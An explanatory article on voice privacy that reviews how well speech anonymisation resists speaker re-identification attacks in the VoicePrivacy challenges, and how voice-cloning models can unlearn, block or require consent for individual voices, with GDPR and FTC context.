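Suppose an employee calls a tip line, the company publishes an altered recording, and her manager has voicemails from ten equally likely suspects. A match with one suspect's voicemail would raise the probability that that suspect made the call from 10% to about 70% at an EER of 4.6%, as with unaltered speech, but only to about 14% at an EER of 41%.

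### Better attackers

In 2025 the organisers invited teams to attack seven of the 2024 anonymisation systems. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks submitted by eleven teams. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. The most successful approach started with a speaker verification model trained on ordinary speech and adapted it to the altered clips, whereas the official attacker was trained from scratch.

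The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, but that the best methods still offered a moderate amount, with an EER above 25%. The conclusion of their 2026 paper instead gives four top systems EERs below 20%. This seems to be a mistake, since the paper's discussion puts them at 20% or more, and even the largest reported cut, 44%, would leave an EER that began above 40% at more than 22%. At an EER of 25%, one match would raise the manager's probability to 25%, and a match on a second, independent clip would raise it to 50%.

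The 2026 edition has adopted a stronger official attacker. It starts from a large pretrained speech model, learns from about 9,000 hours of speech that voice conversion software has altered, and then adapts to the system under test. These are the English baselines:

| Baseline | EER | WER | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| B2, which shifts the resonances of the voice | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
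| B3, described above | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| B4, which regenerates the words as audio tokens in another voice | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| B5, which combines compressed features with a replacement voice | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

B5 had an EER of 34% in 2024. Some of the fall may come from a change in the test, which now also compares men's voices with women's. These pairs are easier to tell apart if the altered clip still reveals the speaker's sex.

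The B2 result shows that a simple voice changer can make speech noticeably harder to transcribe while giving little protection against an attacker who has the same software.

### Reliable matches behind a reassuring average

*VoxGuard*, which criticizes the EER for being an average, also tests an attacker who acts only when nearly certain. The test uses B5 and 100,000 pairs of clips, and in half of the pairs both clips come from the same speaker.

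The attacker had 30 altered clips of each target and a retrained verification model. In one version of the attack, the attacker averaged the 30 clips' embeddings and compared the result with the new clip. In the other, the attacker compared the new clip with each of the 30 and kept the highest similarity.

| Method | EER | True matches found at 0.1% false matches | True matches found at 0.01% false matches |
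|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 embeddings | 36.3% | 1.15% | 0.18% |
| Closest of 30 embeddings | 35.1% | 19.3% | 18.8% |

The two attackers have almost the same EER, but at the strictest setting the first finds about 90 of the 50,000 true matches and the second about 9,400. The exact figures are uncertain because that setting allows only about five false matches among the 50,000 different-speaker pairs. A similar gap at a false-match rate of 0.1%, which allows about 50, suggests that the difference is real. The paper attributes the gap to averaging, which dilutes the few clips that closely resemble the new one. With 200 clips per target, the second attacker found 52.8% of true matches at the strictest setting.

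For the manager with ten suspects, a match at an EER of 35% raises the probability from 10% to only about 17%. A match at the second method's strict threshold raises it to more than 99%. The second method finds no match for about four clips in five, so most employees would not be identified, but those who were would have almost no protection.

*VoxGuard* compares attackers on a single anonymisation system, so it doesn't show which of the 2024 entries has the worst hidden cases. Random mixtures are likely candidates, because they put some clips through a type of voice conversion that typically had an EER of 10% or less on its own. An attacker who could recognise those clips could focus on them.

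### Rhythm and words also identify people

Replacing the embedding changes the sound of the voice but not necessarily the speaker's speaking habits. Two baselines in the 2026 multilingual track, BM2 and BM3, provide a useful comparison. Both transcribe the clip and synthesise the text in an invented voice. BM2 also gives the synthesiser an altered version of the speaker's pitch and loudness, along with the original length of each sound. BM3 provides none of this, so the synthesiser generates the delivery from the text.

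| Average of four languages | EER | WER | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 5.5% | 5.7% | 78.9% |
| BM2, keeps much of the speaker's delivery | 11.8% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| BM3, discards it | 40.5% | 22.0% | 24.8% |

The invented voice did little to hide the speaker when the speaker's delivery remained in the recording, even though the software had randomly changed the pitch and loudness. This fits other studies that Tomashenko and colleagues cite, in which the timing of speech sounds helped attackers identify speakers after anonymisation. Neither baseline preserved much of the emotion in the speech.

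BM3's EER was about 46% to 47% in French, Spanish and German but only 23% in English. The synthesiser receives almost nothing but the words, so the words are the most likely clue to the speaker's identity. The clips come from audiobooks, and two clips from one reader may come from the same novel and mention the same characters. One entry in the 2025 attackers' contest learned from text alone, though it broke the rules by using a language model that its team had not declared. A caller who often mentions the same people and places, such as Priya and Mill Road, is exposed in a similar way even if software changes her voice.

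### Profiles inferred from anonymised speech

Attackers may also be able to identify a speaker without recognising the voice, if they can guess enough about the person. Rahman and colleagues tested this with the sex, age group, accent and profession of 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2. Based on their true attributes, 39% of the speakers had a unique combination, and 65% had one held by fewer than five of the 72.

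They then inferred the attributes from one clip per person, either unaltered or after one of four challenge baselines. The guesses from altered speech were poor. Accuracy on sex fell from 99% to about chance, at 53% with B5 and 47% with B3. Many speakers still had a rare profile, and none of the baselines clearly reduced the share of people in groups smaller than ten.

However, a rare profile doesn't identify the speaker if it is wrong. If the software labels a young Dutch athlete as an elderly British politician, her profile may be unique but lead an attacker to somebody else. Wrong labels can help an attacker only if they are the same across several clips of one person.

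The team therefore also simulated an attack that matches the inferred profile against those of the 72 known speakers. When the known profiles came from unaltered recordings, the attacker failed 67% of the time with unaltered clips and 71% to 82% with altered ones, compared with 98.6% for a random choice. When the attacker had the speakers' true attributes instead, he failed less often with clips altered by B5 (58%) than with unaltered clips (72%).

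That last figure is hard to accept as a share of all 72 speakers. A correct match requires all four guesses to be right, and the attacker guessed age correctly for only about 36% of B5 clips, so it should have failed at least 64% of the time. The rates may leave out speakers whose profile matched nobody, in which case they overstate the risk.

However, the attacker in this study was ignorant in the challenge's sense, because his classifiers had learned only from unaltered speech. *VoxGuard* trained simple classifiers on speech that B5 had altered, and they recovered sex and accent almost perfectly. Its experiments chose replacement voices by sex and accent, so the classifiers may have partly detected traits of the new voice rather than traits leaked from the original. Together, the two studies suggest that attributes leak to an attacker who retrains, but the size of the leak is uncertain.

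### How the organisers respond

The organisers accept much of this criticism. In their 2026 paper, they say that the EER can hide the fact that some people remain easy to identify, and that a high EER may reflect a weak attacker rather than good anonymisation. They recommend that separate teams build the anonymisation systems and the attacks. They also discuss other measures, including the one by Bäckström and colleagues, which is expressed in bits.

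They also defend the contest's limited scope. Hiding the voice is one of several protections, and they note that even a perfect disguise may not be enough if the speaker gives a name or location, which other tools would have to remove.

Despite these concessions, the 2026 edition still groups entries by EER, with minimum targets of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranks them within each group by WER and emotion score. A single familiar number makes entries easy to compare within one edition, but *LiveAnon* (2026), a paper on anonymising live speech, warns that EERs from the 2024 and 2026 tests are not directly comparable because the attacker has changed. The organisers also collect the altered speech so they can apply other measures after the contest.

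### Training on anonymised speech

Developers of speech recognisers have the most to gain from anonymised speech because they need only the words. They can also transcribe the original clip and attach that transcript to the anonymised version. Anonymisation errors then distort the sound but leave the transcript correct.

In 2020 and 2022 the organisers tested this use by training recognisers on altered speech and measuring their WER. In 2024 they switched to a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, a test they consider closer to what listeners experience. Either test can mislead when used for the other's purpose. A recogniser trained on altered clips can learn to handle their distortions, so it may accurately transcribe speech that people find hard to follow.

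Attackers also train their own verification models on altered speech. The success of these models is bad for privacy because it shows that the clips retain a lot of detail about speakers. That detail is still not enough for developers who want to recognise speakers, as the earlier experiment with anonymised versions of VoxCeleb2 showed.

Assigning a new pseudo-speaker to every clip harms voice cloning, which relies on grouping clips by speaker. Anonymization would also remove part of what models of emotion or health are supposed to learn.

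Even for speech recognition, the safest methods give up much of the benefit of recording real people. A system that transcribes a clip and synthesises speech from the transcript keeps the wording of natural conversation but removes most of the accents, hesitations and unusual pronunciations. A developer could make synthetic speech from any text without recording anyone. Speakers whom recognisers already transcribe poorly would probably lose the most, because the first step depends on a recogniser that can transcribe them accurately. The 2026 test recogniser made errors on about 6% of words in unaltered speech in the four languages, and on 22% after BM3.

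The privacy scores may also not hold for ordinary recordings. The challenge tests whether speakers can be identified from clean audiobook speech with one reader at a time. It doesn't test phone calls, background noise, children or people talking over each other. One study that the organisers cite found that anonymising noisy VoxCeleb2 clips can distort the words.

### Why altered speech may still be personal data

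Altered speech, like a trained model, is anonymous under the GDPR only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the speakers. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities named three risks to consider: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring information about them. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the EER does not reflect these criteria. They cite a 2025 framework based on singling out and linking, which showed larger remaining risks than the EER indicated.

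Most of the systems described here would have trouble meeting that standard. An attacker who can reliably match one clip in five has linked records, and a company could hardly call such an attack unlikely when the method is public. What people say may also identify them, even if their voice is well hidden. A system that passes on only text has the strongest case for anonymity, provided that someone also removes names, places and other identifying details.

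If the company keeps the originals and can look up which recording an altered clip came from, the clip is pseudonymised, and the GDPR still treats it as personal data in the company's hands. Some researchers deliberately build in this link so that investigators can recover the original voice. The Council's proposed rule on pseudonymised data might not help even a recipient without such a link, since the recipient could still identify the speakers by retraining a verification model.

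Altering a recording is a use of personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis for doing it even if the result is anonymous. If the result is not anonymous, speakers keep their rights over it, including the right to ask for deletion. Those rights become harder to use if the developer has given every clip a different voice and discarded the labels, because it can then find one person's clips only by running the attack that the anonymisation was meant to defeat.

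## Removing one speaker from a voice-cloning model

Anonymisation comes too late for someone whose recordings a company has already used to train a model. If an audiobook narrator withdraws her consent and the company deletes all her files, the model does not change, because the recordings were needed only during training, to adjust its parameters.

The company could retrain the model from scratch without her, but the new model could probably still imitate her. VoiceBox, for example, a speech synthesis model that Meta introduced in 2023, is trained to fill in hidden stretches of recordings using the text and the surrounding sound. To do this for thousands of speakers, it has to learn to pick up any voice from a short sample. Given three seconds of someone's speech and a new sentence, it can say the sentence in that voice, even if, as with AudioLM, the speaker was not in its training set.

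The narrator may therefore want the company to stop using her recordings and, separately, want its model to stop speaking in her voice. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of some data, or a particular ability, without retraining it from scratch.

### Training a model to ignore a voice

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, applied unlearning to voice cloning. They trained their own copy of VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks by some 7,000 readers, then chose ten readers to remove. Each had about 20 minutes of speech, of which the team set aside five for testing. Their best method works like this:

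1. Software copies the trained model and freezes the original.
2. It gives the original a sentence from one of the removed reader's recordings, but no sample of a voice. The original reads the sentence in a random voice, which changes each time.
3. It gives the copy the same sentence together with the reader's recording, and adjusts the copy's parameters to bring its output closer to the random-voice version.
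4. In about four out of five training examples, it trains the copy on other readers in the ordinary way, so that the copy can still clone them.

The training reduces a combined penalty,

L = 0.2 × L(other readers) + 0.8 × L(removed readers),

in which the larger weight helps make up for the removed readers' smaller share of the examples. The random voices also serve a purpose. If the copy always lowered the reader's pitch by the same amount, someone could raise it again and recover the voice.

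The team measured the cosine similarity between speaker embeddings of the sample and of the generated speech. In real recordings, two clips of the same person had an average similarity of 0.66, and clips of two different people averaged 0.09.

| Model | Similarity, removed readers | Similarity, other speakers | WER, removed readers | WER, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
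| Retrained without the ten readers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary training run in reverse on the ten readers | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Random-voice method | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Full retraining hardly reduced the model's ability to imitate the ten readers. The random-voice method reduced the similarity between the imitations and the readers' real voices to the level of strangers, while similarity for other speakers fell by only about 3%. On a scale from 1 to 5, twenty-five listeners rated the similarity of the removed voices at 4.44 before removal and 1.28 after.

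The method also worked for speech from outside the training set, where similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. For people who sounded like a removed reader, similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. The model got slightly worse at other tasks, such as repairing noisy recordings.

The test clips came from the same audiobook collection as the training clips, so they can't show whether the removal holds when the narrator speaks on the phone or has a cold.

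### Removed voices can come back

Kim and colleagues also tried to reverse the removal by training the altered model on the ten readers again. With one minute of speech per reader, similarity stayed at 0.162, but with 15 minutes it rose to 0.735, higher than in the original model. The longer training also lowered similarity for everyone else to 0.303, and the team concluded that an attacker could not restore the original model. That does little to protect the narrator, whose voice did return. The team's better argument is that anyone with 15 minutes of her speech could train an ordinary synthesiser on it anyway.

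The attack used only the removed readers' speech, which may explain the damage to other voices. *From Dormant to Deleted* reports a more worrying result in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the removed examples was about 50%, but further training on only the remaining examples raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%.

In voice cloning, a removed speaker's voice can also return without any attacker. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) processed removal requests one at a time, as a company would have to. The 2025 method reduced the first speaker's similarity from 0.721 to 0.164, but it rose back to 0.612 when the team removed a second speaker. Each removal includes ordinary training on other voices, which strengthens the model's general ability to copy people, and nothing in the second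 round preserves the first removal.

A company could prevent this by keeping the recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion and removing them all again each time. That would defeat much of the purpose, and it took an estimated 87.5 hours on two graphics processors by the third request. The team's alternative stores a summary of the parameter changes that each removal used. It confines a new removal to the 30% of parameters that matter most for the current speaker and least for everyone else, and then applies

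δ′ = δ − U Uᵀ δ,

where δ is the change the new removal calls for and U holds the directions of earlier removals. If the first removal moved two parameters along (1, 0) and the second calls for a change of (3, 4), the software applies only (0, 4).

After three removal requests, which took about 3.5 hours each, the removed speakers' similarity scores were 0.172, 0.148 and 0.124. In a longer run of five requests, the removed speakers' scores all stayed below 0.2. Other speakers' average score fell from 0.649 to 0.557 after three requests, a larger loss than in the 2025 experiment. The company also has to keep a record, derived from each removed speaker's recordings, of which parameters mattered for that speaker. It's unclear whether the law would treat this record as the speaker's personal data.

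### Larger numbers and other models

Most of the good results come from VoiceBox. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) repeated the 2025 method on F5-TTS, another voice-cloning model, with ten speakers. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity scores fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 for the removed speakers, and also fell from 0.678 to 0.549 for other speakers.

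Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, removed 1, 15 and 100 speakers from the StyleTTS2 model. They measured how well similarity scores separated removed voices from permitted ones, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The best score was 0.95 for one speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. A popular service could easily receive more than 100 removal requests.

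They also warn that when the model avoids one removed speaker's voice, its output may resemble another's. With 100 removed speakers, the similarity between the output and the closest other removed speaker averaged at least 0.91, above their recogniser's same-speaker threshold of 0.86. But the unaltered model scored 0.94 on this measure, so much of the resemblance may come from the recogniser giving high similarity scores to many different voices.

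### Blocking a voice

A company can leave the model unchanged and check each uploaded voice sample against a list of people who have opted out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried this with one blocked speaker and a recogniser's default threshold. The filter replaced so many permitted samples with other people's that similarity for permitted speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but they become more common as the list grows. Even at a false-match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, a list of 10,000 people would block about 10% of legitimate users.

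Lee and colleagues instead intervene while the model is generating speech. Their software uses one recording of the person who opted out to compute how the model's internal numbers differ from the average for 30 other people, then subtracts that difference. This needs no training, and it reduced similarity to the person's voice about equally for people in the training data (0.657 to 0.477) and people outside it (0.668 to 0.488). The remaining similarity is much higher than the 0.169 from unlearning in VoiceBox, although scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable. The company must still recognise whose sample it has received, so it has to store something that identifies the people who opted out.

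Checking the output for blocked voices is harder still. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) compared clones with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. A recogniser trained on English speech wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside this list to an actor on it. At the same threshold, it missed 32% of the clones that one system made of listed actors. A recogniser trained on Japanese voice actors cut the false match rate to between 1.5% and 10%. Voice actors are especially hard to tell apart because their trained voices are similar and each performs in many styles, but they are also among the people most likely to ask for blocking.

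### Asking the speaker before cloning

Consent checks put the burden on the person who wants a clone, so they can protect people who have never heard of the company. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech synthesis service, describes a fairly strict check. To order a "professional clone", trained on one to five minutes of speech, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud in the browser within 15 minutes. Software checks the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings.

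The developers report that the voice comparison rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs. They tested only 13 people. The 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count, because a single rejection among the 84 same-speaker pairs would be 1.2%.

The service refuses to synthesise a pending test sentence itself, but an impostor could also have another company's model read it in the victim's voice. The service's own quick clones, made from 3 to 30 seconds of audio, average a similarity of about 0.65, and the check accepts anything above 0.45. If the check uses the same recogniser, a good clone would usually pass. For quick clones, the service requires only the user's statement that the speaker has agreed.

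### What the narrator can verify

| What the company does | What this gives the narrator | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes her files | No further training on them | The model keeps anything it learned from them |
| Retrains without her | A model that owes nothing to her recordings | The model can clone her from a sample |
| Unlearns her voice | Samples of her speech no longer produce her voice | Her voice may return after an update |
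| Blocks matching samples or output | The service refuses most attempts to clone her | The filter misses some, and the company holds her voiceprint |
| Requires live consent | A stranger needs her, or a convincing fake of her | The company may still train on her recordings |

She can test the cloning service by uploading a clip of herself and listening to the result. If the clone fails, she still won't know whether the company changed the model or only added a filter, and she will have no evidence about the training data. She would need the company's records for that, because membership tests on a single recording are unreliable.

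Unlearning is easier to evaluate in speech recognisers because they don't produce voices, so full retraining is a proper standard for comparison. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports removing five speakers from a recogniser fine-tuned on 100. For the removed speakers, a classifier that used the model's internal numbers to guess whether a speaker had been in the training set scored 60.1% before removal, 52.7% after full retraining and 52.6% after unlearning. However, its score for the speakers who stayed rose from 70.4% to 74.8%. The paper treats a high score for these speakers as a sign that the removal was well targeted, but the rise also means that the model reveals slightly more about them.

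### Orders to delete models

Regulators have usually dealt with whole datasets and models. The US Federal Trade Commission set this pattern with its 2021 action against Everalbum. In 2022, a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023, the Commission required the doorbell company Ring to delete models derived from customer videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Later that year, it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face images and algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The Alexa order was milder because it left existing models in place.

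Deletion is much easier when each person has a separate record. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator made the tax authority delete about five million voiceprints it had collected for telephone logins without valid consent. The authority could do this without affecting the voiceprints of customers who had agreed.

Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, national authorities may order a company to delete unlawfully used data or the model. The remedy must be proportionate, and an authority may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. Destroying a model trained on 7,000 readers over one narrator's request would be hard to justify. Unlearning would cost less, but an authority that ordered it would have to specify which recordings the company must test, how low the similarity must be, and how often to repeat the test after updates.

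### Open weights

As with Nvidia's open models, an order can't reach copies that other people have already downloaded. Rite Aid could at least identify the firms that had received its images, but a developer that publishes a model on Hugging Face often can't tell who has a copy. Filters and consent checks don't help either, because they run in the company's own software and anyone running the model elsewhere can leave them out.

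Unlearning changes the model's parameters, so the removal is included in every later download but not in earlier copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want to clone the narrator have no reason to switch to it. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore a voice by training the corrected version further. In the 2025 experiment, 15 minutes of speech was enough, and a working narrator has published many hours.
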